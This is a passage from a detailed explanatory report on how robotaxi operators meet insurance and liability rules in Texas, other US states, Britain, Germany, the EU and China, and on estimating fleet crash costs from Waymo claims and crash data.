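Other Texas rules use "operator" in different ways. Under the *Motor Vehicle Safety Responsibility Act*, the state's general law on financial responsibility, an operator is the person in actual physical control of the vehicle, and a person can be a corporation but not a computer program. TxDMV's handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), describes the operator as whoever causes the ADS to engage, much as California law does when the driver's seat is empty. A company can avoid most of this confusion by buying an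 owner's policy, which must cover damages arising from the ownership, maintenance or use of the vehicle. The policy would then apply without the injured person having to establish who the operator was.

### Minimum cover for one car

In the sixth statement, the operator promises as much coverage as the law requires for the vehicle's "type and use". A robotaxi's use changes during the day, so its minimum coverage changes too.

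Section 1954.003 of the Insurance Code, added by Senate Bill 2807, treats an automated vehicle as a ride-hailing driver for the state's insurance requirements. The Texas Legislature's *Insurance for Transportation Network Company Drivers*, a chapter written in 2015 for people driving their own cars, sets the limits. When the robotaxi is off the app, for example on its way to a repair shop, only the ordinary state minimum applies.

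| What the car is doing | Injury to one person | All injuries in one crash | Property damage | Most the minimum cover pays per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving while off the app | $30,000 | $60,000 | $25,000 | $85,000 |
| Waiting for a ride request | $50,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| On a ride | No separate limit | No separate limit | No separate limit | $1 million for everything |

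A ride begins when the driver accepts the request and ends when the last passenger gets out, so an empty robotaxi on its way to a pickup needs the full $1 million in coverage. The same requirement would apply to some of the empty miles that Waymo reports in California if the cars drove them in Texas. Whether the car is waiting for a request or on a ride, the policy must also include uninsured-motorist coverage and personal injury protection where other Texas laws require them.

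Suppose a robotaxi injures a cyclist, causing $400,000 in losses, and ruins a $5,000 bicycle. The minimum cover would pay $35,000 if the car was off the app, $55,000 if it was waiting for a ride request, and the full $405,000 if it had accepted a ride. In the first two cases, the operator would owe the rest, but the cyclist would have to collect it from the company or from any extra insurance it had bought. A few seconds could change the guaranteed cover by hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the cyclist's lawyer would want the dispatch log. After a collision, a ride-hailing driver must disclose on request whether they were logged on or on a ride, and the same duty should apply to a robotaxi.

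A driverless car has no human driver to buy insurance, so the companies involved must provide it. The ride-hailing chapter lets the driver, the transportation network company (TNC) or both together provide the insurance. Under the bill, any company that takes bookings for driverless rides through its own app is a TNC. Waymo would be the TNC when riders book through its app, and Uber would be the TNC when riders book a Waymo through Uber.

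If a driver's policy lapses or falls short, the transportation network company must provide the required coverage from the first dollar. If this rule applied to a robotaxi, Uber could be responsible for a gap in the insurance Waymo arranged for its cars. The two companies would probably address this in their contract, but an injured person could still rely on the statute.

A TNC also needs its own permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The bill changed the permit's vehicle standards so that automated vehicles do not need four doors, which matters for Tesla's two-seat Cybercab.

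### The self-insurance certificate

Texas drivers can meet the ordinary financial responsibility rule with an insurance policy, a surety bond, a deposit of $55,000 with the state or a county judge, or self-insurance. Senate Bill 2807 refers only to liability coverage and self-insurance, so a bond or deposit may not meet the requirement for an automated vehicle.

To self-insure, a company needs a certificate from the Department of Public Safety under section 601.124 of the Transportation Code. It must have more than 25 vehicles registered in its name and satisfy the department that it can pay court judgments now and in the future. It must also agree to pay the same judgments, in the same amounts, that an insurer would have to pay under an owner's policy. The department can refuse the certificate even if the company meets these conditions.

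The department's financial test is in 37 TAC 25.7. Justia's copy of the rule is current to March 2024, and the department may have amended it since. The company submits accounts audited within the past year, its claims history and a description of how it handles claims. Its cash, marketable securities and accounts receivable must equal its normal monthly operating expenses plus $255,000. Under the rule, the $255,000 covers three claims of $85,000 each, and $85,000 is the total of the ordinary minimums for injuries and property damage.

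A company that spends $20 million a month on operations would therefore need $20.255 million in these assets. The expenses part of the test grows with the business, but the $255,000 is fixed, so it falls from about $9,800 per car for a fleet of 26 to $170 per car for a fleet of 1,500. This makes the certificate weak evidence that a large operator could pay for several serious crashes.

The certificate lasts 36 months and covers only the company named on the vehicle registration. If a robotaxi company leases its cars, the leasing firm may have to qualify instead if it is the one named on the registrations. Two companies can share a certificate if both appear on the registration and both submit accounts.

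After a hearing, the department can cancel the certificate for good cause, such as failing to pay a judgment within 30 days after it becomes final. But a judgment does not count while an appeal is possible, so a company in Tesla's position in the Benavides case could go years without paying and still keep its certificate. The chapter also treats a judgment as satisfied once the company has paid the ordinary minimum, $30,000 for one injured person. Someone with a $2 million judgment could still pursue the rest through ordinary debt collection, but the company would apparently no longer risk losing its certificate over the unpaid amount.

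### Whether a robotaxi needs an insurance policy

Senate Bill 2807 allows an automated vehicle to have "liability coverage or self-insurance". The bill also applies the ride-hailing chapter to the same vehicle. That chapter requires "primary automobile insurance" and sets limits that "the automobile insurance policy" must provide, so it is unclear whether a robotaxi company can use self-insurance while its cars are waiting for rides or carrying passengers.

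The argument for allowing self-insurance starts with the wording of the sixth statement, which requires coverage in "an amount" at least equal to the legal minimum. On this reading, the ride-hailing chapter sets the amount, $1 million during a ride, and the company can choose between a policy and self-insurance. Lawmakers put that choice in the statement that every commercial applicant signs, including robotaxi companies, and it would be odd if the option stopped applying whenever their cars were in service.

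A lawyer who thinks robotaxi rides require a policy could point to the ride-hailing chapter, which allows only insurers authorized in Texas and eligible surplus lines insurers, which specialize in risks the ordinary market avoids, to provide the insurance. Insurance that meets the chapter's requirements automatically satisfies the general financial responsibility law, but the chapter does not provide that meeting the general law satisfies its own requirements. The bill that mentions self-insurance also applied the chapter's coverage requirements to automated vehicles without adding an exception. Self-insurance would still have a use if robotaxi rides required a policy, because trucks and cars that are off the app also need cover.

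The argument that the law requires a policy looks stronger, mainly because of the amounts. The agreement that comes with a self-insurance certificate covers judgments up to $85,000 per crash. This matches the minimum for a car that is off the app, but it is below the $125,000 total for one waiting for a ride request and far below the $1 million for one on a ride. Even if the law allows self-insurance during rides, the company would need to commit to more than the standard certificate provides, and the rule has no procedure for doing so.

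TxDMV's published material does not settle the matter. The department repeats the phrase "liability coverage or self-insurance" in its program guide, refers to "required motor vehicle insurance" in its April announcement, and calls for "standard liability insurance" in its police handout. None of the nine public comments on its rules raised the question. Because the department does not ask for proof, a company could sign the statement under either reading and get its authorization. The dispute would probably surface only after a serious crash, when an injured person or another insurer looked for a policy.

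A cautious operator could buy a $1 million policy from an eligible insurer and still pay for most of its losses by having its captive reinsure the policy, as in the arrangement described earlier. A captive that issued the policy itself would have to be an authorized or eligible surplus lines insurer in Texas.

A policy with a large self-insured retention, which might leave the operator to pay the first $500,000 of each claim directly, might not meet the Texas requirement. The ride-hailing chapter requires its policies to follow the law on personal car insurance, and that law lets the compulsory cover exclude only the first $250 of one person's injury claim, $500 for injuries to several people and $250 of property damage. If those limits apply to robotaxi policies, the insurer would have to pay the injured person almost from the first dollar and then bill the operator, as with a deductible.

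### Registered fleets

TxDMV's public list of authorized vehicles shows how many cars depend on these statements. On May 28, 2026, it included 577 vehicles from Waymo, 42 from Tesla and 35 from Amazon's Zoox. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) notes that this was the first official count of Tesla's robotaxis, almost a year after the service began. Avride, another self-driving car developer, ranked second with 317, according to a Serbian news report from June, *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026). All four companies exceeded the 25-vehicle threshold for a self-insurance certificate, assuming that the cars were registered in their own names.

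By November, Tesla had overtaken Waymo. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports these counts after Tesla added 201 vehicles on November 17:

| Company | May 28, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | Vehicles on the November list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 42 | 1,507 | 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys |
| Waymo | 577 | 1,321 | 874 Jaguar I-Paces and 447 Ojais |

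Tesla added 285 Cybercabs on November 26, bringing its Cybercab total to 1,107, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). If the number of Model Ys had not changed, Tesla would have had about 1,840 vehicles on the list.

A car on the list may not be carrying passengers. Companies add and remove their own vehicles, and riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. In mid-November, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin, though more than 50 were parked in a Dallas lot before a planned launch there.

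## Meeting the requirement in other states and countries

The statement a company signs in Texas does not carry over to other states, because each state sets its own insurance rule for self-driving cars. *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, repeats the common but partly wrong claim that 38 states have such rules, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. The count is right under a generous definition, but both ends of the range are wrong.

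### How much cover the states require

Smith (2026) counted the 38 states for the Connecticut legislature's research office in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*. A table from the same month by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety shows a requirement in only 33. The other five are Colorado and Connecticut, where Smith cites statutes; Illinois and Minnesota, which rely on executive orders; and Oregon, which uses a voluntary form.

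| Minimum cover | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| The same as for an ordinary car | 19 states, including Arizona, Iowa and North Carolina |
| $1 million to $2 million | Oklahoma and Pennsylvania ($1 million); Alabama ($1 million for commercial operators); Louisiana ($2 million for commercial vehicles) |
| $5 million | California and New Mexico; Maine, New York, Vermont and Washington for testing |
| More than $5 million | Massachusetts, for testing |

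Iowa has the lowest figure in Smith's list. An owner there needs $20,000 of cover for one injured person, $40,000 for all injuries in a crash and $15,000 for property damage, so a minimum policy pays at most $55,000 per crash. At the high end, a company testing in Massachusetts needs $1 million of auto liability cover plus $10 million of umbrella liability, a form of excess cover.

The Arkansas figure probably comes from trucking. IIHS's table *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) lists the state's range as $750,000 to $5 million, depending on the vehicle and its commercial purpose. Federal minimums for trucks cover the same range, from $750,000 for ordinary freight to $5 million for the most dangerous cargo.

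These lists can also understate the insurance a robotaxi needs, because a state's ride-hailing law may set a higher minimum. Smith lists Texas among the states with ordinary car minimums, at $85,000 per crash, but the state's ride-hailing chapter raises that to $1 million during a ride.

Twelve states have no insurance rule specific to self-driving cars. Montana is unusual in allowing the cars on its roads without such a rule, though the ordinary duty to insure a car presumably still applies there. New Jersey is considering a bill that would require at least $5 million in coverage.

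### California's $5 million

California's figure comes from section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 38750*. The requirement applies to the "manufacturer" of the autonomous technology, including a company that installs its own system in another maker's car. Waymo therefore has to meet it, whichever app the passenger uses.

A company needs three permits in turn from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the $5 million requirement applies to each:

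1. a permit to test with a safety driver
2. a permit to test without a driver
3. a permit to deploy, which a company needs before it can charge for rides

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a rewrite of the rules on April 28. Ordinary cars must now complete 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before moving to the next. The insurance provisions changed little. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the DMV's new testing rules, kept the $5 million requirement for both testing permits, and the final deployment rules refer back to the same proof requirements.

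The company can choose among three forms of proof. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets out what each one requires.

| Proof | What the company has to show | Who pays the injured person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance policy | The insurer's name and registration number, the policy number and dates, and the insurer's certificate that the policy satisfies section 38750 | The insurer |
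| Surety bond | A $5 million bond from a surety company admitted in California, in force for as long as the permit | The company, or the surety if the company fails to pay a final judgment |
| Self-insurance | Audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the past three years, an independent accountant's opinion, and no unpaid final judgment from a vehicle collision | The company |

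A bond is closer to a guarantee than to insurance. The surety company pays only after the operator has failed to, and it can normally demand repayment from the operator.

California is much stricter than Texas, which accepts a signed statement. The California DMV checks a company's insurer, or its accounts if it self-insures, before issuing a permit. The testing rules also bar a company from running its cars if its proof of coverage lapses. A self-insured company with a $2 million crash judgment against it has to pay in full to keep its certificate, whereas in Texas paying the ordinary minimum would apparently be enough.

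The self-insurance test is still fairly easy for a large operator to pass. Net worth counts vehicles and equipment as well as cash, so a debt-free company could qualify with 25 robotaxis worth $200,000 each and almost nothing in the bank. The Texas test is better in this respect because it counts only cash, securities and money owed to the company. Neither test raises the required amount for fleets likely to produce more claims. California requires the same $5 million from a company with ten cars as from Waymo, which drove 33.3 million miles in the state in one quarter.

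The $5 million is also not clearly a limit for each crash. Maine requires $5 million "per occurrence" and New York requires it for each vehicle, but California's bond is a single sum that several large unpaid judgments could use up.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires proof for a deployment permit "in addition to" the proof for testing. Read literally, this means a company that tests new software while selling rides needs two sets of $5 million. The vehicle's owner must also carry the state's ordinary coverage, which since 2025 has been $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for all injuries and $15,000 for property. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, has separate requirements for robotaxis, according to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech.

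### Arizona, Nevada, Florida, Georgia and Michigan

Other states where robotaxi companies operate or test have set quite different rules. The amounts below come from Smith, and a set such as 25/50/15 means $25,000 for one person's injuries, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash and $15,000 for property damage.

| State | Minimum cover | Accepted proof | Who counts as the driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
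| Arizona | 25/50/15 | Whatever the law accepts for an ordinary car | No licensed driver needed at Levels 4 and 5 |
| Nevada | $5 million to test; $1.5 million for a robotaxi network | Testing: policy, self-insurance, bond or cash deposit. Network: policy | No licensed driver needed in the car at Levels 4 and 5 |
| Florida | $1 million on a robotaxi network, plus personal injury protection | Policy | The ADS, when engaged |
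| Georgia | 100/300/50 | Policy or self-insurance | Whoever causes the car to move with the ADS engaged |
| Michigan | 250/500/10, plus cover for medical costs | Insurance under the state's no-fault law | The ADS or a remote assistant, for traffic law |

IIHS and Smith give different figures for Nevada and Georgia. The $5 million IIHS gives for Nevada is the testing requirement. A company carrying passengers falls under the $1.5 million rule for networks. For Georgia, IIHS reports the same cover as for ordinary vehicles, but the state's statute refers to the limits for limousine companies, which supports Smith's higher numbers.

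How a state defines the driver could affect how an injured person frames a claim. Florida, like Texas, treats the software as the operator, so a company there might argue that it was not driving. That would be harder to argue in Georgia, where the definition covers whoever set the car moving. Arizona's low minimum reduces the cover an injured person can count on if the company has bought no more than the law requires, but it doesn't reduce what the company owes.

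Michigan comes closest to deciding in advance who is liable. A 2016 law created SAVE projects, in which a manufacturer runs a fleet of automated vehicles within boundaries it chooses. The manufacturer must accept liability for any incident that is the ADS's fault while the ADS is driving. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Vehicle Code* still contained that rule in August 2025.

The rule settles who pays, but an injured person must still show that the ADS was at fault, and the law does not explain what fault means for software. The duty is also subject to Michigan's no-fault system, in which a person's own insurance normally pays medical bills and only serious injuries support a claim for pain and suffering. A manufacturer outside a SAVE project does not take on the duty.

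A company that does not build cars can join only if it counts as a manufacturer under Michigan Legislature's *2022 PA 0179* (2022). It must have made automated vehicles that meet federal standards, driven them a million miles with a test driver, and obtained $10 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance.

Changing Lanes, which wants every state to make operators accept liability before they get a permit, wrote that no jurisdiction had formally adopted such a rule. Michigan is a partial exception, since manufacturers there certify themselves and accept liability only for at-fault incidents. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor warned in 2012 that strict manufacturer liability could make smaller companies uninsurable. The newsletter replies that people wrongly predicted the same about adaptive cruise control in 1993, and that insurers can price a known duty more easily than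 an unpredictable verdict. The cruise control comparison is the weaker argument, because a company running driverless taxis has far more to insure than one selling cruise control. A start-up might still find Michigan's $10 million condition difficult to meet.

### One level of cover for several states

A company could buy separate insurance in each state, but a single fleet policy with state amendments is usually simpler. Suppose an operator runs robotaxis in six of the states already described. Its minimum cover per crash, leaving aside medical and uninsured-motorist cover, would be:

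| State | Minimum cover per crash |
| --- | --- |
| Arizona | $65,000, unless ride-hailing rules require more |
| Georgia | $350,000 |
| Florida | $1 million |
| Texas | $1 million during a ride |
| Nevada | $1.5 million |
| California | $5 million |

A limit of $5 million would meet the amount in all six. The operator would then have to deal with three further points:

- **Form of proof.** California and Georgia accept self-insurance, but Florida's and Nevada's network rules call for a policy, and the Texas ride-hailing chapter probably does too. Self-insuring in California would save the operator from buying a policy for that state only.
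- **Extra cover.** Florida requires personal injury protection, and Michigan would add medical cover if the operator expanded there. The policy needs an amendment for each state that has such a rule.
- **Shared limits.** If the $5 million were also a yearly limit, one large crash in Phoenix could leave the operator without the proof that California requires. It could avoid this with a separate California limit or a policy with no yearly cap.

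Expanding into one more state can change how an operator insures its cars everywhere. A test programme in Boston would need the $10 million umbrella policy, and the operator might find it easier to extend that policy to every state than to keep it for a few cars.

Minimum coverage would fall far short of damages like those in the Benavides case, where the jury put compensation at $129 million before punitive damages, about 26 times California's requirement. A sensible operator would use state rules to choose the kind of policy and base the amount of coverage on its estimate of the worst plausible crash.

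### Bills before Congress

Federal law could replace some of these state rules, though the bills now before Congress mostly leave insurance alone. The main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could become the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

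The bill would require a company to have a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe. A state could not then enforce a law that stopped the company from making or selling the system. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that an industry group representing Waymo and others had pushed for the bill, while unions resisted it.

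States would keep their authority over insurance, registration and traffic, among other powers, according to a summary by the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk. Injured people could still bring common-law negligence and product liability claims against a company that complied with the federal rules, but the company could cite its federal safety case to a jury as evidence that it had been careful.

California's $5 million insurance rule might survive in a weaker form. The state enforces it by refusing a permit. A company with a federal safety case could argue that the permit itself is now an unlawful barrier, and if that argument succeeded, California would have to enforce the rule another way. The bill would also bar some state rules that require manufacturers to report crashes. Insurers and injured people use such reports, including the California data on Waymo's 201 collisions in one quarter,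 so losing them could make claims harder to price and prove.

The other bill is further along but matters less to robotaxis. The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill, on May 22, 2026. According to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, its self-driving provisions concern commercial motor vehicles and might override some state and local rules. That federal category is based largely on weight, and a five-seat robotaxi would normally be too small to qualify. A different House committee handles rules on the design of ordinary cars, and Holland & Knight (2026) noted in June that the bills that committee had passed contained no major self-driving provisions. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

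### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer is directly liable to the people harmed, who do not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness.

In Britain, the cyclist from the Texas example, with $400,000 in losses, would show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, and the insurer would have to pay. The insurer could then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. The companies would still argue about the code, but only after the cyclist had been paid.

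The Act has several limits:

- The insurer pays less if the injured person was partly to blame.
- It does not have to pay under the Act for damage to the automated car itself, and there is a cap on other property damage, currently £1.2 million per accident.
- A policy can exclude the insured person's own injuries if they tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. Other victims still get paid.

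The exemption from motor insurance is narrow, covering vehicles in the service of the Crown and those of certain public bodies, such as councils and police forces. If one of these vehicles is uninsured and causes an accident while driving itself, its owner is liable in the insurer's place. A private robotaxi company does not qualify, however much money it has, and needs a policy from an authorised insurer. It could still bear most of the cost by agreeing to reimburse the insurer or by having its captive insurer reinsure the policy.

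The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. A car in an early trial without that status would fall under ordinary motor insurance and negligence law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up the full approval system, which the government planned to have running in the second half of 2027. Each approved vehicle will have a company responsible for how it drives, which must be of good financial standing.

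### Germany's strict liability of the keeper

Germany has a much older rule with a similar result. The keeper of a vehicle, usually the person or company that runs it and pays its costs, is liable for harm caused by its operation, even if nobody was at fault. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, and the victim's own fault can reduce the payment. The keeper must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly against the insurer.

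For a robotaxi, the keeper would normally be the operator. In *Liability and Safety*, Trüstedt explains that the victim only has to prove that the damage occurred while the vehicle was in operation. A software error is therefore treated like a brake failure, and the insurer can seek the money from the manufacturer afterwards. Trüstedt heads the global property and casualty business at the insurer Allianz, whose subsidiary will insure Waymo in London and Munich, so he has a commercial interest in a system that requires motor insurance. But he is right that this system spares victims a product liability case.

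German lawmakers kept this system when they amended the road traffic law for automated cars in 2017 and 2021, but they doubled the caps on a keeper's strict liability for accidents that happen while an automated system is driving. The cap for deaths and injuries is €10 million per accident instead of €5 million, and the cap for property damage is €2 million instead of €1 million. Someone with larger losses can still sue for negligence or a product defect, where the traffic law's caps don't apply.

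Germany's compulsory minimum cover for injuries is €7.5 million per accident. A robotaxi operator with only that much cover could owe another €2.5 million even if it did nothing wrong, although ordinary German policies often have far higher limits. The operator also cannot use its terms of service to exclude this no-fault liability to paying passengers. As in Britain, the exemptions from compulsory insurance are mainly for public bodies, so a private company cannot simply self-insure.

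### The EU's new product liability directive

The keeper's insurer often seeks reimbursement from the manufacturer, and a new EU law should make that easier. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces product liability rules from 1985, which still apply to older products.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product, so the developer of a driving system can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. It also counts a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, which matters for robotaxis because a developer that runs its own fleet may never sell a car.

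Several other changes would help a person hurt by a robotaxi:

1. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as driving logs.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
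3. A company cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the car went into service, if it came from a software update, or a missing safety update, under the company's control.

The first two changes deal with the problem in the Benavides case, where the plaintiffs needed an outside researcher to recover data from Tesla's car. The company can rebut a presumption, and in most countries it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

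The directive does not require companies to buy insurance, and it excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for business. If a robotaxi hit a plumber's work van and broke the plumber's arm, the plumber could claim for the arm under the directive but would need another legal route for the van. In Germany, the plumber could claim for the van under the robotaxi keeper's liability.

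The motor insurer pays the victim under national traffic law and can then claim against the developer using the victim's rights under the directive. When the developer is also the operator, the same company may face both claims, and its motor and product insurers would have to agree how to split the cost.

### China

China also has compulsory insurance that pays first, but it covers only up to 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) per accident. National rules from 2021 require companies testing automated cars on public roads to have at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance for each vehicle, or a guarantee letter for the same amount. Under a Shenzhen regulation that took effect in August 2022, if a car with no driver is at fault, its owner or manager pays, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. Allianz's *Autonomous mobility in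 the US, China, and Europe* describes a national approach of adjusting policy as problems appear. Other cities have their own rules, so an operator expanding from Shenzhen to Beijing has to check local law.

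## Estimating what a fleet's crashes will cost

Legal minimums mostly ignore how often a company's cars crash. An operator deciding how much money to set aside, or an insurer deciding what to charge, has to make its own estimate. The basic sum is short:

expected cost = miles driven (in millions) × claims per million miles × average cost per claim

Insurers call the number of claims per million miles the frequency and the average cost of a claim the severity. A fleet that drives 10 million miles, with 0.5 claims per million miles at $20,000 each, should expect five claims costing $100,000 in total. Injury claims are rarer than claims for dented cars and cost much more, so an actuary calculates the expected cost of each kind separately and adds the results. PYMNTS reported in October 2026 that insurers price robotaxis by the mile, which fits this method.

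### The Swiss Re and Waymo claims study

The best public figures for claim frequency come from a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo et al.), which counted third-party liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), an actuarial paper, uses the study as its baseline and gives its count as nine claims for property damage and two for injury.

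The study compared Waymo with all human drivers in the same areas and with drivers of recent models that have modern driver assistance. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the first group, and 86% and 90% fewer than the second. These percentages give a rough estimate of how many claims each group would have produced over the same distance.

| | Waymo | All human drivers | Humans in recent models |
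| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property claims over 25.3 million miles | 9 | about 75 | about 64 |
| Injury claims over 25.3 million miles | 2 | about 25 | about 20 |
| Property claims per million miles | 0.36 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Injury claims per million miles | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, co-wrote the study. But outsiders seeking compensation file the claims, so Waymo has less control over the count than it would over its own crash statistics. The choice of human benchmark leaves more room for judgement than the claim count does.

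Two injury claims are very few to base a price on. If claims arrive at random at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Under that model, a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 0.24 to 7.2 claims. Over 25.3 million miles, that is about 0.01 to 0.29 injury claims per million miles. The same calculation for the nine property claims gives 0.16 to 0.68 per million miles.

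Even 0.29, the top of the range, is less than a third of the human rate, so the finding that Waymo causes fewer injury claims looks sound. The price of insurance is much less certain, because an insurer that used the top of the range would charge 3.6 times as much to cover injuries as one that used the central figure. Injured people can also take years to claim, so the count for recent miles may still rise.

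Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, more than ten times as many as the study covered. At the study's rate, those miles would have produced about 21 injury claims, which would narrow the range to roughly 0.05 to 0.12 claims per million miles. Waymo and its insurers presumably know how many claims there have been, but the company's public safety page gives up-to-date figures for crashes rather than claims.

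### Newer crash data

Most public crash data come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) manually reviewed the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for *Rise of the machines*, a study by the insurer-funded IIHS. They counted 977 incidents after removing duplicates, then excluded about a quarter because the car was on private property, a person was driving it, or the incident was not really a crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down on the car.

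For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its door. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Driverless Waymos had 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on similar roads had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers.

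Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did 3% worse, but that figure is based on two crashes.

An insurer would also want to know who caused these crashes, because a crash caused by another driver should not normally lead to a claim against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was in front. Ten crashes in 50 million miles is 0.2 per million miles, about half the combined claim rate of 0.43 in the Swiss Re study. The gap seems plausible, since people also file claims for scrapes they would never report to the police.

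Nearly half of the 64 Waymos involved in crashes were empty. About 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was aboard. If Waymo cuts its empty miles, its injury claims per mile could rise even if the cars drive the same way.

The main weakness of the IIHS study is that the crash reports are often vague, so the researchers had to guess. Its data also end in 2024 and include no driverless miles on freeways. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer than humans "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The result applies only to Waymo because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage (Jergler, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

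Waymo updated its own analysis in September 2026 to cover five cities, now including Atlanta. These are the main results from Waymo's safety page, counting crashes regardless of fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

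The last row amounts to about three crashes in 271 million miles. The human benchmark is the least certain part of the table. For San Francisco, Waymo puts human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busier districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, and they help explain why Waymo looks 90% better than humans in San Francisco on its own figures and 76% better on IIHS's. An insurer pricing Waymo's fleet can largely ignore this disagreement, because it needs Waymo's own crash rate, not the ratio of that rate to the human one.

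### Why a federal crash report is not a claim

Federal crash reports offer a larger sample than the 11 claims in the Swiss Re study, but an insurer that treated reports as claims would charge about 13 times too much. Jang counted 648 Waymo crash reports in the same four cities from June 2025 to April 2026. Over an estimated 116 million miles, that is 5.59 reports per million miles, compared with 0.43 claims per million.

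Crash reports outnumber claims against operators partly because companies must report a crash even when they didn't cause it. Many reported crashes are also very minor. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. People may not notice a mark on a bumper, or may not bother to claim for it.

The reporting order originally covered any physical contact, but an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 set damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. Waymo (2025) noted the change in the release notes for its safety data, which from then on drew on two separate federal files. A company may therefore have filed fewer reports in the second half of 2025 without becoming safer.

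Dividing a company's crash reports by 13 would not give its number of claims either. The ratio compares Waymo's claims from one period with its crashes from a later one, after the threshold had gone up. A company whose cars cause a larger share of their crashes would have more claims per report.

Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla does not publish the cars' mileage, so any estimate of their crash rate depends on a guess about how far they drove. To match Waymo's 5.59 reports per million miles, they would have had to drive 2.5 million miles. At 50,000 miles per car per year, about what a Waymo covers, that would take an average of 75 cars over the eight months. Tesla started with about a dozen and expanded the fleet slowly.

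Tesla's cars probably crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, perhaps several times as often. An insurer still can't get a claim rate from that comparison, because other drivers seem to have caused some of the crashes, and because claims from a fleet with safety monitors are a poor guide to what the same software will cost without monitors.

### Blending a city's record with everyone else's

Suppose an insurer has to set a rate for Phoenix. It could use Phoenix's own record, which is relevant but may be distorted by luck, or the average for all cities, which is steadier but less relevant. Actuaries usually blend the two, a method called credibility weighting. The version Jang starts from is the Bühlmann–Straub formula of 1970:

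blended rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the overall rate

The credibility weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and equals w / (w + K), where w is the number of miles driven in the city and K measures chance variation relative to real differences between cities. Z rises with the number of miles. It also rises when the real differences are larger, because the cities' average is then a poorer guide to any one of them.

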